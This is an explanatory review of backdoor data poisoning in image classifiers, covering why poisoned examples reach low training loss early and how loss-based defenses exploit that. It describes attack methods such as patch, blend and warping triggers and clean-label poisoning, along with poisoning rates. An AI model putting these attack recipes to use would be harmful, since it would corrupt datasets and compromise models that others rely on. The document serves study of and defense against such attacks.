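# Why neural networks learn poisoned examples before clean ones, and how defenses and attacks use the difference

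## Backdoor poisoning and training loss

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of a training set so that the trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but returns an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. Most research on the attack concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Developers often gather training pictures from sources they cannot verify. They usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on pictures held back from training, but this does not expose a backdoor because those pictures do not contain the trigger.

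Training loss may expose backdoor poisoning. In many experiments, networks fit the poisoned images within the first few passes through the data, well before they fit most of the clean ones. The loss, which every training run already computes, therefore falls earlier on the poisoned images.

### One poisoned image

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the basic attack. Suppose an attacker wants a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, to classify other things as birds. The attacker picks a photograph of a frog, overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in one corner with a black-and-white pattern, and changes the label from "frog" to "bird". Other randomly chosen pictures get the same pattern and label. A developer then trains the network on the whole set in the ordinary way. Only the corner pattern supports labeling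 the frog "bird", so the network can reduce its error by learning that the pattern means "bird". At test time, the network classifies a picture of a truck as a bird if the attacker adds the pattern, and as a truck otherwise.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 and planted a working backdoor by poisoning only 75 of 50,000 pictures. The trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office after sticking a yellow Post-it note on it, and their backdoored network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

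In the CIFAR-10 example, "bird" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The frog with the patch and the false label is a poisoned example, and a picture the attacker has not altered is a clean example. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, so 75 poisoned pictures give a rate of 0.15% and 5,000 give 10%. Some papers instead report the poisoned share of the target class, which gives a figure ten times higher for the same attack on CIFAR-10. For example, Turner and colleagues poison 6% of one class, which is 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set.

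Two numbers describe the resulting network. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out pictures that belong to the target class anyway:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

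Here $f$ is the network, $T$ adds the trigger to picture $x$, and $y$ is the true class. If bird pictures were not excluded, a flawless network without a backdoor would score 10% on ten equally large classes, because it would recognize the birds.

Attackers and defenders both want high clean accuracy, but an attacker wants a high attack success rate and a defender wants one near zero. These two measures can make a defense look better than it is, because if the network labels a triggered picture of a truck as a ship, and ship isn't the attacker's target class, the attack counts as a failure even though the label is wrong. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, therefore also reports how often the network classifies triggered pictures correctly.

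### What the attacker and the defender control

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hires someone else to train a network, so their attacker controls the whole training process. Research on early loss mostly assumes a weaker attacker, who can only tamper with some of the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that such an attacker can still succeed without knowing the network or the rest of the training data. They added 57 face pictures with a digitally drawn pair of purple sunglasses to a training set of around 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%.

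*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) assumes a defender who has full control over training but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, how many there are, or whether there are any. A company that trains its own models on outside data is in roughly this position. It can monitor the network at every step, slow the training down, repeat it, or drop examples. But a defense that drops examples on suspicion will also discard good data when nobody has attacked the dataset.

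### Attacks with and without false labels

Attacks that change labels, as in the frog example, are dirty-label attacks. Anyone who opens the picture can see that it shows a frog labeled "bird". These attacks also require access to the labeling process, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Clean-label attacks avoid both problems by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class, so a bird with a patch added is still correctly labeled "bird".

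Keeping the labels correct makes the attacker's job much harder, because a network can recognize a bird by its shape and has little need to learn the patch. When Turner and colleagues stamped the patch on correctly labeled pictures, the attack failed. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) reports a clean-label attack that worked on handwritten digits with a faint brightness ramp as the trigger, but it needed a lot of poison. With 20% of the target digit's pictures altered, the attack success rate was between 23% and 77% depending on the digit; with 40%, it was between 69% and 91%. For comparison, the paper cites label-changing attacks that succeed with 1 to 4% of samples corrupted.

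Turner and colleagues got around this difficulty by damaging the real content first. They added a small, computed disturbance (adversarial noise) to each bird picture, which made the bird hard for a network to recognize, though a person could still see it. Then they added the patch. Because the network could no longer easily use the bird to predict the label, it relied on the trigger instead, and 75 such pictures gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. How soon a network learns a trigger may therefore depend on what else in the picture could predict the label, as well as on the trigger itself.

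### The standard attacks

A handful of attacks recur throughout the literature, usually under short names:

- BadNets overwrites a small patch of the picture with a fixed pattern, as in the frog example.
- Trojan also uses a fixed pattern, but Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, compute it from an existing network so that it excites a few chosen neurons very strongly.
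- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture; at a blend ratio of 0.2, each pixel is one fifth trigger and four fifths original.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds a faint sinusoidal ripple of brightness to pictures of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds no pattern at all but bends the picture slightly, always in the same way.
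- Dynamic, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each picture, one that does not work on other pictures.
- CL, short for clean-label, is the attack of Turner and colleagues with adversarial noise and a patch.

The original Trojan, WaNet and Dynamic attacks were designed for the stronger attacker, who also controls training. Studies that assume data poisoning alone use only the triggers from these attacks. Li and colleagues, for instance, used the Dynamic attack's finished trigger generator to prepare a poisoned training set in advance.

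The full WaNet procedure also trains on pictures with other distortions and correct labels. These are related to the cover samples of later attacks, which keep their correct labels but carry the trigger itself. Nguyen and Tran found that without the extra pictures, networks tended to learn pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp. A loss curve for "WaNet" may therefore show the learning of either one, depending on whether the experimenters included those pictures in the training set.

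### Epochs and cross-entropy loss

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Within an epoch, the network processes the images in small batches and updates its weights after each batch. Turner and colleagues used batches of 50, so an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1,000 updates, and their full run of 100,000 updates lasted 100 epochs.

For each picture the network returns a probability for every class. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the label that the picture carries in the training set. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is

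$$\ell = -\ln p$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. A network that knows nothing and spreads its bets evenly over ten classes has p = 0.1 and a loss of 2.30. At p = 0.61 the loss is about 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the label and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The formula uses the label in the file even if that label is false, so a low loss means only that the network can produce that label. For the frog with the patch, p is the probability of "bird". Early in training, p may be 0.1. Once the network has connected the patch with the target class, p may be 0.99, and the loss on this picture is then as low as on a clear photograph of a real bird.

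Training minimizes the average loss, which the software computes from the loss of each picture, so a defender can record the individual losses during training. Because the weights change after every batch, losses recorded during one epoch come from slightly different versions of the network. For a fairer comparison, the defender can pause at the end of an epoch, run the whole training set through the network without changing the weights, and sort the pictures by loss. Neither method requires trusted data or a guess about what the trigger looks like.

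Experimenters who plant the poison know which pictures carry it, so they can plot the average loss of the poisoned examples and of the clean examples as two curves. The distance between the curves at a given moment is the loss gap. If clean examples average 1.2 and poisoned examples 0.1, the gap is 1.1. A defender has only a single list of 50,000 losses, not separated into poisoned and clean. A large gap helps the defender only if the individual losses overlap little, and a clean set always contains some very easy pictures whose loss also falls early.

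Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains images of animals and vehicles, GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. The sizes and accuracies below are from Wu and colleagues, who measured the accuracies using an 18-layer network (PreAct-ResNet18) and clean data. The last column gives the loss of a network that assigns every class the same probability.

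| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images | Clean accuracy | Loss at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 93.65% | 2.30 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32×32 | 39,209 | 98.11% | 3.76 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 | 57.81% | 5.30 |

All three datasets consist of very small images, but they differ in how hard the clean task is, which directly affects the loss gap. If a network learns clean traffic signs quickly, their loss differs less from that of poisoned signs.

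### Precision and recall

Isolation means setting aside the examples that a defense suspects are poisoned. The isolation rate is the share of the training set that the defense isolates. Precision is the share of isolated examples that are poisoned. Recall is the share of all poisoned examples that the defense isolates.

Precision and recall can differ widely. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and a defense isolates the 1% with the lowest loss, or 500. If 450 of those are poisoned, precision is 90% but recall is only 9%. Even if all 500 were poisoned, recall would be only 10%. If the attacker had poisoned only 75 pictures, the 500 could include all of them, but precision would still be only 15%.

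Whether a defender needs high recall or high precision depends on how they use the suspected pictures. A defender who deletes them and retrains on the rest needs almost perfect recall. If 5,000 pictures are poisoned, a recall of 98.5% leaves 75 in the training set, as many as Turner and colleagues needed for a working backdoor. A defender who uses the suspected pictures to train the backdoor out of the network can work with only a few, but needs high precision, because each clean picture among them trains the network to misclassify something it had classified correctly.

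Poisoned examples can also have high loss. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to score a training set with 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, where a random draw would average fewer than one. Their loss was high because they were frogs labeled "bird" and the classifier had not been trained on the trigger. A network trained on the poisoned set itself learns the trigger, and the same pictures then have low loss. After enough epochs, most clean pictures do too, and the ranking is no longer useful. A defender without trusted data can therefore use loss to find the poisoned examples only if the network learns them much sooner than the clean ones.

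## Loss curves recorded while image classifiers train

### Poisoned pictures with and without the trigger

Turner and colleagues made an early record of the loss on poisoned pictures to find out why their clean-label attack worked. They applied the attack to 300 automobile pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a residual network (a common kind of convolutional network) on the resulting dataset. During training, they measured the loss on those 300 pictures with and without the patch. They then repeated the experiment with each of the other nine classes as the target.

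With the patch, the poisoned pictures' loss was about the same as that of clean pictures throughout training, and often much lower. Without the patch, their loss stayed high to the end, even though the network did well on ordinary test pictures. The network had therefore fitted the poisoned pictures by relying heavily on the patch, and had learned little from the cars in them.

Part of that high loss comes from the adversarial noise that this attack adds before applying the patch. In a dirty-label attack, the loss without the trigger should be high because the label doesn't match the image, as when a picture of a frog is labeled "bird".

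The comparison with clean pictures is rougher because Turner and colleagues compared the median loss of the poisoned pictures with an average loss. A few confident mistakes can raise an average a lot without moving the median, so the median would probably be lower even if both groups had the same spread of losses. They also describe the training run as a whole and do not report how soon the loss on the poisoned pictures fell.

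### Nine attacks on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a network on each poisoned set, and plotted the average loss of the poisoned and clean examples separately as training progressed. Six of the attacks were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. The other three were feature-space attacks, which target the network's internal representation of a picture more than the picture's pixels. Feature collision (FC) and the latent backdoor attack (LBA) compute their changes by optimization, while the deep feature space trojan attack (DFST) uses a generator network to change the picture's style.

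Li and colleagues trained a WideResNet-16-1 classifier, a small convolutional network with 16 layers, for 100 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 20 and again at epoch 70. They used no data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training pictures, because it can weaken the attacks.

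For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. For all except SIG, FC and LBA, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs, while the clean loss was still declining steadily. Li and colleagues note that feature-space attacks can slow the drop somewhat, but this applies only to FC and LBA. The loss for DFST, another feature-space attack, fell as quickly as for the simple patch.

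| Attack | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | Yes |
| Trojan | 100% | Yes |
| Blend | 100% | Yes |
| Dynamic | 100% | Yes |
| CL | 99.83% | Yes |
| DFST | 99.76% | Yes |
| SIG | 99.46% | No |
| LBA | 99.13% | No |
| FC | 88.52% | No |

The clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, alter only pictures in the target class. Ten percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 pictures, the size of one class. If Li and colleagues applied the 10% poisoning rate to the whole training set, as they state, these attacks altered every picture in the target class. A real attacker could rarely do that, and the loss curves for these two attacks may look different when most of the class is clean.

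Li and colleagues also recorded loss curves for BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The poisoned loss fell faster per epoch at higher rates. However, an epoch contains 500 poisoned pictures at 1% and 5,000 at 10%, so a network trained at 1% needs 20 epochs to process as many poisoned pictures as a network trained at 10% processes in two. The slower fall at 1% therefore doesn't show that the network needed more examples of the trigger to learn it.

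### Repeats and an exception

Li and colleagues also recorded loss curves on GTSRB with the same small network, and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet with a larger one, ResNet-34. They present these curves as similar results but give no numbers. They recorded only BadNets, Trojan and Blend, all of which the network had learned within two epochs on CIFAR-10. They did not record SIG, although they tested their defense against it on both datasets. The added curves therefore support the finding for attacks that the network learned quickly on CIFAR-10, but do not show how slower ones behave on other data.

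In 2019, Shen and Sanghavi reported the opposite, that networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training. Li and colleagues reply that the earlier work covered only simple BadNets attacks. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because BadNets is also one of the attacks for which Li and colleagues found the poisoned loss falling first.

Wu and colleagues later found a case, also involving BadNets, in which the gap disappeared. They recorded loss curves on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, varying the attack, poisoning rate and trigger intensity. In most cases the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss. In some BadNets runs, though, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked in those runs, with an attack success rate on test images far higher than the clean accuracy.

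Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation raises the training loss on BadNets examples. The BadNets patch is small, and a random crop can cut it off, leaving a frog labeled "bird" with nothing to support the label. If cropping removes the patch one time in ten, and the network then gives "bird" a probability of 0.01, the loss on those crops is 4.6. This adds 0.46 to the average loss on poisoned examples, even if the network is perfect whenever the patch is present. Clean loss can easily fall below 0.46. The attack still succeeds if the test pictures aren't cropped, because the patch is then always present.

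Turner and colleagues had seen a related effect in their clean-label attack. Random crops and flips made a patch in one corner nearly useless, so the researchers restored the attack by putting the pattern in all four corners. Developers normally augment training images, so the curves that Li and colleagues recorded without augmentation may show a clearer separation between poisoned and clean examples than a developer would see. If cropping is the cause, a defender could avoid the problem by measuring losses on uncropped images.

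Wu and colleagues also counted forgetting events, in which the network classifies a training picture correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. The network rarely forgot a poisoned picture once it had learned it, which suggests that the early drop in loss lasts.

More recently, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy instead of loss. The researchers added a two-layer shortcut from the input to the final classifier of a WideResNet-16-1, averaged the predictions of the shortcut and the main network, and trained the combined network on CIFAR-10 under five attacks. In the early epochs, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the main network but a lower clean accuracy. So even a very small network can learn a trigger early, when it classifies clean images less well than the larger one. This result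 fits the loss curves, but it comes from a modified network and does not show what happens to individual training examples.

### Attack strength and speed of learning

Li and colleagues conclude from their nine curves that the stronger the attack, the faster the loss on poisoned examples falls. If this were generally true, the most effective attacks would also be the easiest to spot.

Li and colleagues measure strength by attack success rate, and the three attacks with the lowest rates are the three slow ones, which fits the claim. But eight of the nine rates lie between 99.13% and 100%. SIG, which was slow, and DFST, which was fast, differ by 0.3 percentage points, or about 30 pictures in a test set of 10,000. Another training run could reverse that order. Only FC is clearly weaker, and it is the example Li and colleagues give. One weak attack cannot establish a general relation, especially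 since the nine attacks also differ in trigger type and in whether they change labels.

Their BadNets runs at different poisoning rates create a further difficulty. The loss fell noticeably faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 1%, but the attack success rates were almost the same, at 100% and 99.52%. Most of these attacks have success rates close to 100% once training is finished, so comparing those rates can't reveal differences that appear in the loss curves.

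Wu and colleagues also conclude that stronger poisoning is learned faster, but they mean something different by strength. They changed the number of poisoned pictures and the intensity of the trigger within the same attack, and the poisoned loss generally fell faster as either increased. This is better evidence because fewer things changed at once, but it supports a narrower claim, that more poisoned pictures or a more intense trigger speeds up learning. An attack with a few faint triggers could be highly successful and still be learned slowly.

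Li and colleagues also give a reason to expect the general relation. A trigger that is hard to learn will either fail or need more poisoned examples, and attackers want to avoid both. This seems right, but it only shows that the network must learn the trigger at some point in training, and a trigger that takes 30 epochs to learn may still work well at epoch 100.

Availability attacks are a different type of poisoning. They alter the training pictures so that the network performs badly on all ordinary pictures, and they involve no trigger at test time. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared 25 of these attacks on CIFAR-10. For each one, they recorded the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5 and the highest test accuracy the network reached in 100 epochs. This peak accuracy was lower for the attacks that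 the network learned sooner.

The relation with speed is for peak accuracy, and final accuracy was a poor guide to the peak across the attacks. One attack left the network with a final accuracy of about 8%, but accuracy had peaked at 57% early in training, so a developer who stopped at epoch 8 would have had a far better network. The study makes a link between speed and strength more plausible in general, but it can't confirm one for backdoors, where the attacker poisons a small share of the data and wants ordinary accuracy to stay high.

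### From average to individual losses

The two curves separate early, so Li and colleagues considered stopping training after a few epochs and deleting the pictures with the lowest loss. They rejected this because the curves show averages, so some poisoned examples can still have a high loss, and because many clean examples also have a low loss if training continues past about epoch 20.

Average losses can hide overlap between poisoned and clean pictures, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 5,000 of CIFAR-10's pictures are poisoned. The network has learned 4,900 of them, with a loss of 0.02 each, but not the other 100, which have a loss of 4 each. Of the 45,000 clean pictures, 4,500 are very easy and also have a loss of 0.02, while the rest have a loss of 1.3. The average loss is 0.10 for the poisoned pictures and 1.17 for the clean ones, so the two curves are far apart on a plot.

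A defender who deletes every picture with a loss below 0.05 removes 4,900 poisoned pictures and 4,500 clean ones, for a recall of 98% and a precision of 52%. The 100 poisoned pictures that remain may be enough for the attacker, since Li and colleagues report that the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned pictures.

Turner and colleagues plotted the median loss and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the pictures' losses. Their plots leave out the highest quarter, which matters most here. With 300 poisoned pictures, that quarter contains 75, which can be enough for a working backdoor.

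Differences between classes add to the overlap between poisoned and clean losses. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, point out that some classes have a lower average loss than others even without poison. The examples with the lowest losses in the whole training set can therefore consist mostly of clean images from an easy class.

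Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, plotted the losses of individual pictures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% Blend poison. Most of the poisoned pictures had a low loss after training, but so did some of the clean ones, and the researchers conclude that no fixed threshold can divide the set precisely. They used reverse cross-entropy, which for a picture with a single label comes to

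$$\ell_{\text{reverse}} = C\,(1 - p)$$

with $p$ as before and $C$ a positive constant. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss cannot exceed a fixed maximum, which makes it easier to choose a threshold in advance. But both losses fall as $p$ rises, so for a given network they rank the pictures in exactly the same order. If a clean picture ranks among the poisoned ones by one measure, it does so by the other.

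The time available for separating poisoned examples from clean ones also depends on the training schedule. Li and colleagues expect many clean examples to have a low loss after epoch 20, the same epoch in which they first cut the learning rate. Such a cut often makes the training loss drop abruptly, so a different schedule could change when clean examples reach a low loss. In their test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the 500 pictures with the lowest loss at the end of epoch 20 were poisoned, which is why their defense changes the training loss to keep the two groups apart.

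Searching for poisoned examples by their low loss assumes that the network learns them first. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports that networks learn the poisoned examples from some attacks more slowly than clean data. Against those attacks, the search would select clean examples instead.

### Larger datasets and vision transformers

Few recorded loss curves cover large datasets or vision transformers, which are image networks that process a picture as a sequence of small tiles. The ImageNet subset that Li and colleagues used has full-sized pictures of 224×224 pixels, but only 12,406 of them, about a quarter as many as CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues ran their attacks and defenses on Tiny-ImageNet and on a vision transformer, but recorded loss curves only for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues tested their defense on the full ImageNet and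 on vision transformers, but described the early epochs only for CIFAR-10.

The losses of clean and poisoned pictures may be harder to tell apart on harder data. Zhao and Wressnegger found them more intermingled on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network struggled to learn the clean pictures, and they blame the overlap for an existing defense's failure there. However, that defense splits training into stages, so these losses don't come from an ordinary training run.

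Pretraining is another reason for caution with vision transformers. Developers often start from a network already trained on a large image collection and then train it briefly on their own data. Such a network can already recognize many ordinary objects, so its clean loss may also fall within the first epoch or two, leaving a smaller gap between the clean and poisoned losses. But the poison may stand out more in other ways. Zhu and colleagues compared the internal representations of BadNets pictures in two ResNet-18 networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and one trained from scratch. The poisoned pictures formed a fairly isolated group in the pretrained network but were mixed in with the clean ones in the other.

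## Experiments that vary the amount of poison, the trigger and the model

Li and colleagues recorded loss curves for nine attacks, but the attacks differ in several ways at once, so the curves can't show why a network learns one sooner than another. Other researchers have kept the attack fixed and changed the amount of poison, the strength of the trigger or the model.

### Learning curves over the weight of the poison

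Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, let the poison into training by degrees. They train a classifier to minimize

$$L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights, $L$ for the loss, $D$ for the clean training examples and $P$ for the poisoned ones. The last term is a regularization penalty, which discourages large weights and so keeps the classifier simple. A larger λ makes the penalty heavier. At β = 0 the poison has no effect, and at β = 1 the loss on the poisoned examples has its full weight.

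For each value of β, the researchers train a classifier and measure its loss on test pictures with the trigger. Plotting this loss against β gives a backdoor learning curve. If the loss is low at β = 0.1, the classifier can learn the backdoor from poison with a tenth of its normal weight.

The slope of the curve at β = 0 measures how strongly a clean classifier responds to the first trace of poison. At β = 0 the weights are at a minimum, so the gradient of the training objective (its rate of change with respect to each weight) is zero. A slight increase in β adds a small multiple of $g_{\text{train}}$, the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training pictures. The weights must then shift to bring the total gradient back to zero, and the shift changes the loss on triggered test pictures, whose gradient is $g_{\text{test}}$. The result is

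$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The slope is steeply negative when poisoned training pictures and triggered test pictures pull the weights in the same direction. The regularization penalty adds to $H$, which tends to flatten the slope.

The same expression appears in work on influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. Cinà and colleagues' slope is the sum of these influences over all pairs of a poisoned training picture and a triggered test picture. For simple classifiers, a developer can therefore estimate vulnerability to a given attack without retraining on the poison. The researchers rescale the slope to lie between −1 and 1:

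$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\left.\frac{dL}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

A value near 0 means that the classifier hardly responds to the poison, and a value near 1 means that it responds very strongly.

Cinà and colleagues describe a steep curve as fast learning, but β is the weight given to the poisoned examples, not the time spent training. A classifier at β = 0.1 has completed training with lightly weighted poison, so it differs from a network one tenth of the way through an ordinary run. The curves show how little poison is enough for a classifier to learn it, which may be related to how early in training a network learns it.

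### The amount of poison

Cinà and colleagues first tested simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, on pairs of classes with 1,500 training pictures per pair. The pairs included the digits 7 and 1, airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For the photographs, the classifiers used features from AlexNet, an older pretrained network. They tested poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and the curves fell more steeply as the rate rose. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor quickly even at low rates, while heavily regularized ones generally learned it slowly.

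In ordinary training runs, Wu and colleagues found faster learning with more poison or a stronger trigger, but they changed only one of the two at a time. They kept the Blend attack's blend ratio at 0.2 while varying the poisoning rate, and kept the rate at 10% while varying the strength of the Blend and SIG triggers. These runs therefore don't show whether a strong trigger can make up for a low poisoning rate.

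As with the three-rate BadNets curves of Li and colleagues, the rate may have an effect simply because a higher rate puts more poisoned pictures in each epoch. Plotting the loss against the number of poisoned pictures processed would help separate this from any other effect of the rate. Whatever its cause, the slower fall in loss matters to a defender who ranks pictures after a set number of epochs.

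Changing the poisoning rate in a clean-label attack can also change what the network has to learn. Wu and colleagues used Li and colleagues' defense to isolate 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with low early loss under Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. All 500 were clean when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all 500 were poisoned when it was 10%. If these rates refer to the whole training set, the 5% attack left 2,500 clean pictures of the target class and the 10% attack left none. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the missing clean pictures as to the added poison.

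In an earlier version of their paper, Wu and colleagues reported that networks rarely forget poisoned pictures. In the later version, they found that under the Blend attack, networks forgot a smaller share of poisoned pictures as the poisoning rate and trigger strength rose, but this share fell below the share for clean pictures only when both were high enough. A defender facing a small amount of poison or a faint trigger therefore can't assume that an early drop in loss will last.

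### The size and strength of the trigger

Cinà and colleagues doubled the side of the patch from 3 to 6 pixels on digits and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, they used a faint pattern over the whole picture and raised its maximum intensity from 10 to 75. In each case the learning curve fell faster, especially for flexible classifiers. These are large changes. The smaller CIFAR-10 patch covers a sixteenth of the 32×32-pixel picture, and the larger one covers a quarter.

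A regularized linear classifier can learn a large or bright trigger with a smaller penalty on its weights. Suppose the classifier must add an amount $m$ to its score whenever it receives a patch of $k$ white pixels, each with value 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are $m/k$ on each pixel, and their squares add up to $m^2/k$. Doubling the side of the patch quadruples $k$ and cuts the penalty to a quarter, as does doubling the brightness of the pixels. Consistent with this, Cinà and colleagues found that when a linear classifier learned the backdoor, its weights grew in the corner with the patch.

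Random cropping can remove the trigger patch from a training picture, which is probably why the poisoned loss fell even more slowly than the clean loss in some of Wu and colleagues' BadNets runs. If so, a larger patch would lower the training loss partly because fewer crops remove it, so researchers who vary the patch size should also train on uncropped pictures.

Several studies examine trigger size and the amount of poison together, but they measure attack success instead of learning speed. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers for image classifiers, found that trigger size affected the attack success rate more than the poisoning rate did. On Tiny-ImageNet, more poison raised the success rate when the trigger size was 4%, but made little difference when the trigger was large.

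*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives an exact trade-off between trigger strength and poisoning rate for a single artificial neuron trained on simple random data. The trigger strength an attacker needs scales as $r^{-1/2}$, where $r$ is the poisoning rate, if the neuron cannot learn new features, and as $r^{-1/4}$ if it can. An attacker with a hundredth of the poison would therefore need a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second. Whether the same trade-off holds for learning speed in a deep network is an open question.

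### The model and the length of training

With simple classifiers, Cinà and colleagues could vary the regularization alone. Heavier regularization generally flattened the backdoor learning curve. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean pictures and a low attack success rate, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. The researchers also identified the seven training pictures that most influenced a chosen prediction. Many of the seven carried the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was heavily constrained.

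The tests on deep networks are harder to interpret. Cinà and colleagues further trained two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes. The influence formula is unstable for deep networks, so they compared the loss after training at β = 0 with the loss after training at a small positive β. The table gives their results for β = 0.01. Because very different slopes can produce similar values of θ near 1, the table also shows the fall in loss on triggered test pictures, calculated from θ.

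| Network | Poisoning rate | Epochs | θ | Fall in loss at β = 0.01 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 1.4 | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 4.5 | 52.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 1.4 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 4.9 | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 1.8 | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 8.0 | 80.7% |
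| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 1.9 | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 8.0 | 95.1% |

Tripling the poisoning rate hardly changed the initial fall in loss, but it more than doubled the attack success rate of ResNet-18 after 10 epochs. Longer training made the initial fall three to four times as large but raised the attack success rate by at most 11 percentage points. In these networks, the size of the initial fall is therefore a poor guide to how well the finished attack works.

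Cinà and colleagues treat the number of epochs as a measure of complexity, because longer training lets a network fit a more complicated function. But longer training also gives the network more updates to learn very lightly weighted poison, and after 10 epochs it may not have finished learning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't record how the loss fell from epoch to epoch.

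ResNet-50 had a higher attack success rate than ResNet-18 in every matched pair. It was also more accurate on clean pictures, so it may just have learned both tasks better. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studied models that learn to match pictures with captions, also found that larger models were easier to poison. Neither result shows that a larger network learns a trigger earlier relative to clean data, and the loss gap depends on that timing.

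The effect of the network type depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues compared three convolutional networks at a poisoning rate of 1%. BadNets worked especially well on VGG19, which lacks the shortcut connections of a residual network, while attacks that vary the trigger between pictures generally worked less well on it. Pretraining is another confounder, since *SoK* found that backdoor attacks were easier when the network was trained from scratch. Cinà and colleagues used pretrained ResNets throughout, whereas most of the recorded loss curves come from networks trained from scratch.

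### The gradients of poisoned examples

To find out why poisoned losses fall early, Wu and colleagues also recorded gradients under the Blend attack. Each training example has its own gradient, which indicates how every weight should change to reduce the loss on that example. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how well the examples in a group agree. For one weight, with $g$ the gradient from each example, it is

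$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}$$

Suppose a weight's gradients on four examples are 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 0.02, so the ratio is 50. Gradients of −1, 0, 2 and 3 have the same mean but a variance of 2.5, so the ratio is only 0.4. Wu and colleagues averaged this ratio over all the network's weights, separately for poisoned and clean examples. They did the same with the gradient norm, which is the gradient's size regardless of direction.

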